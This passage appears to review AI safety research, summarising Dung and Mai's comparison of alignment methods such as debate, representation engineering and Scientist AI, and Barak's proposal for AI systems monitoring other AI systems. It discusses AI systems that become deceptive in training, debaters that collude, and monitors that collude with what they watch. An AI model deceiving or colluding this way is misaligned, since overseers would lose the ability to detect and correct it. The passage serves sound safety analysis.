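Dung and Mai found a more promising pair of methods. In *debate*, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and each has a reason to expose the other's errors. In *representation engineering*, researchers find patterns inside a neural network that correspond to ideas such as honesty, and then strengthen or weaken them. Debate might reveal a deceptive system, but it fails if the two debaters collude. Representation engineering doesn't have that weakness, but it might fail on a system that became deceptive early in training. Nobody knows whether the two would work well together in the most capable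 models. Six of the seven methods, including these two, also depend on good behaviour carrying over from training to new situations.

The exception is a proposal called *Scientist AI*, a system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. Dung and Mai expect it to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, which gives companies a strong reason not to build it. Dung and Mai suggest that a publicly funded project might build it instead.

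They call their analysis exploratory, and some of its judgements are shaky. Their table lists iterated amplification, in which people break hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems, as safe from deception and collusion, but they write that it may be prone to both. Counting a method's weaknesses also doesn't show how likely each one is, and one very likely weakness could be worse than five unlikely ones. Even so, a funder could usefully ask which existing methods would fail under the same conditions as each new project.

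Barak would use AI systems to watch other AI systems for signs of misalignment, catch customers who misuse a model, help oversee the government, and check private data without letting people read it. All of these uses depend on the monitoring systems not colluding with the systems or people they watch. Barak thinks present models can do this work because, when they go wrong, they usually misunderstand a task or do it badly rather than secretly pursue an unrelated goal. He doesn't claim that this will remain true as they become more capable. If it stopped being true, the protections against several quite different dangers could fail at the same time.
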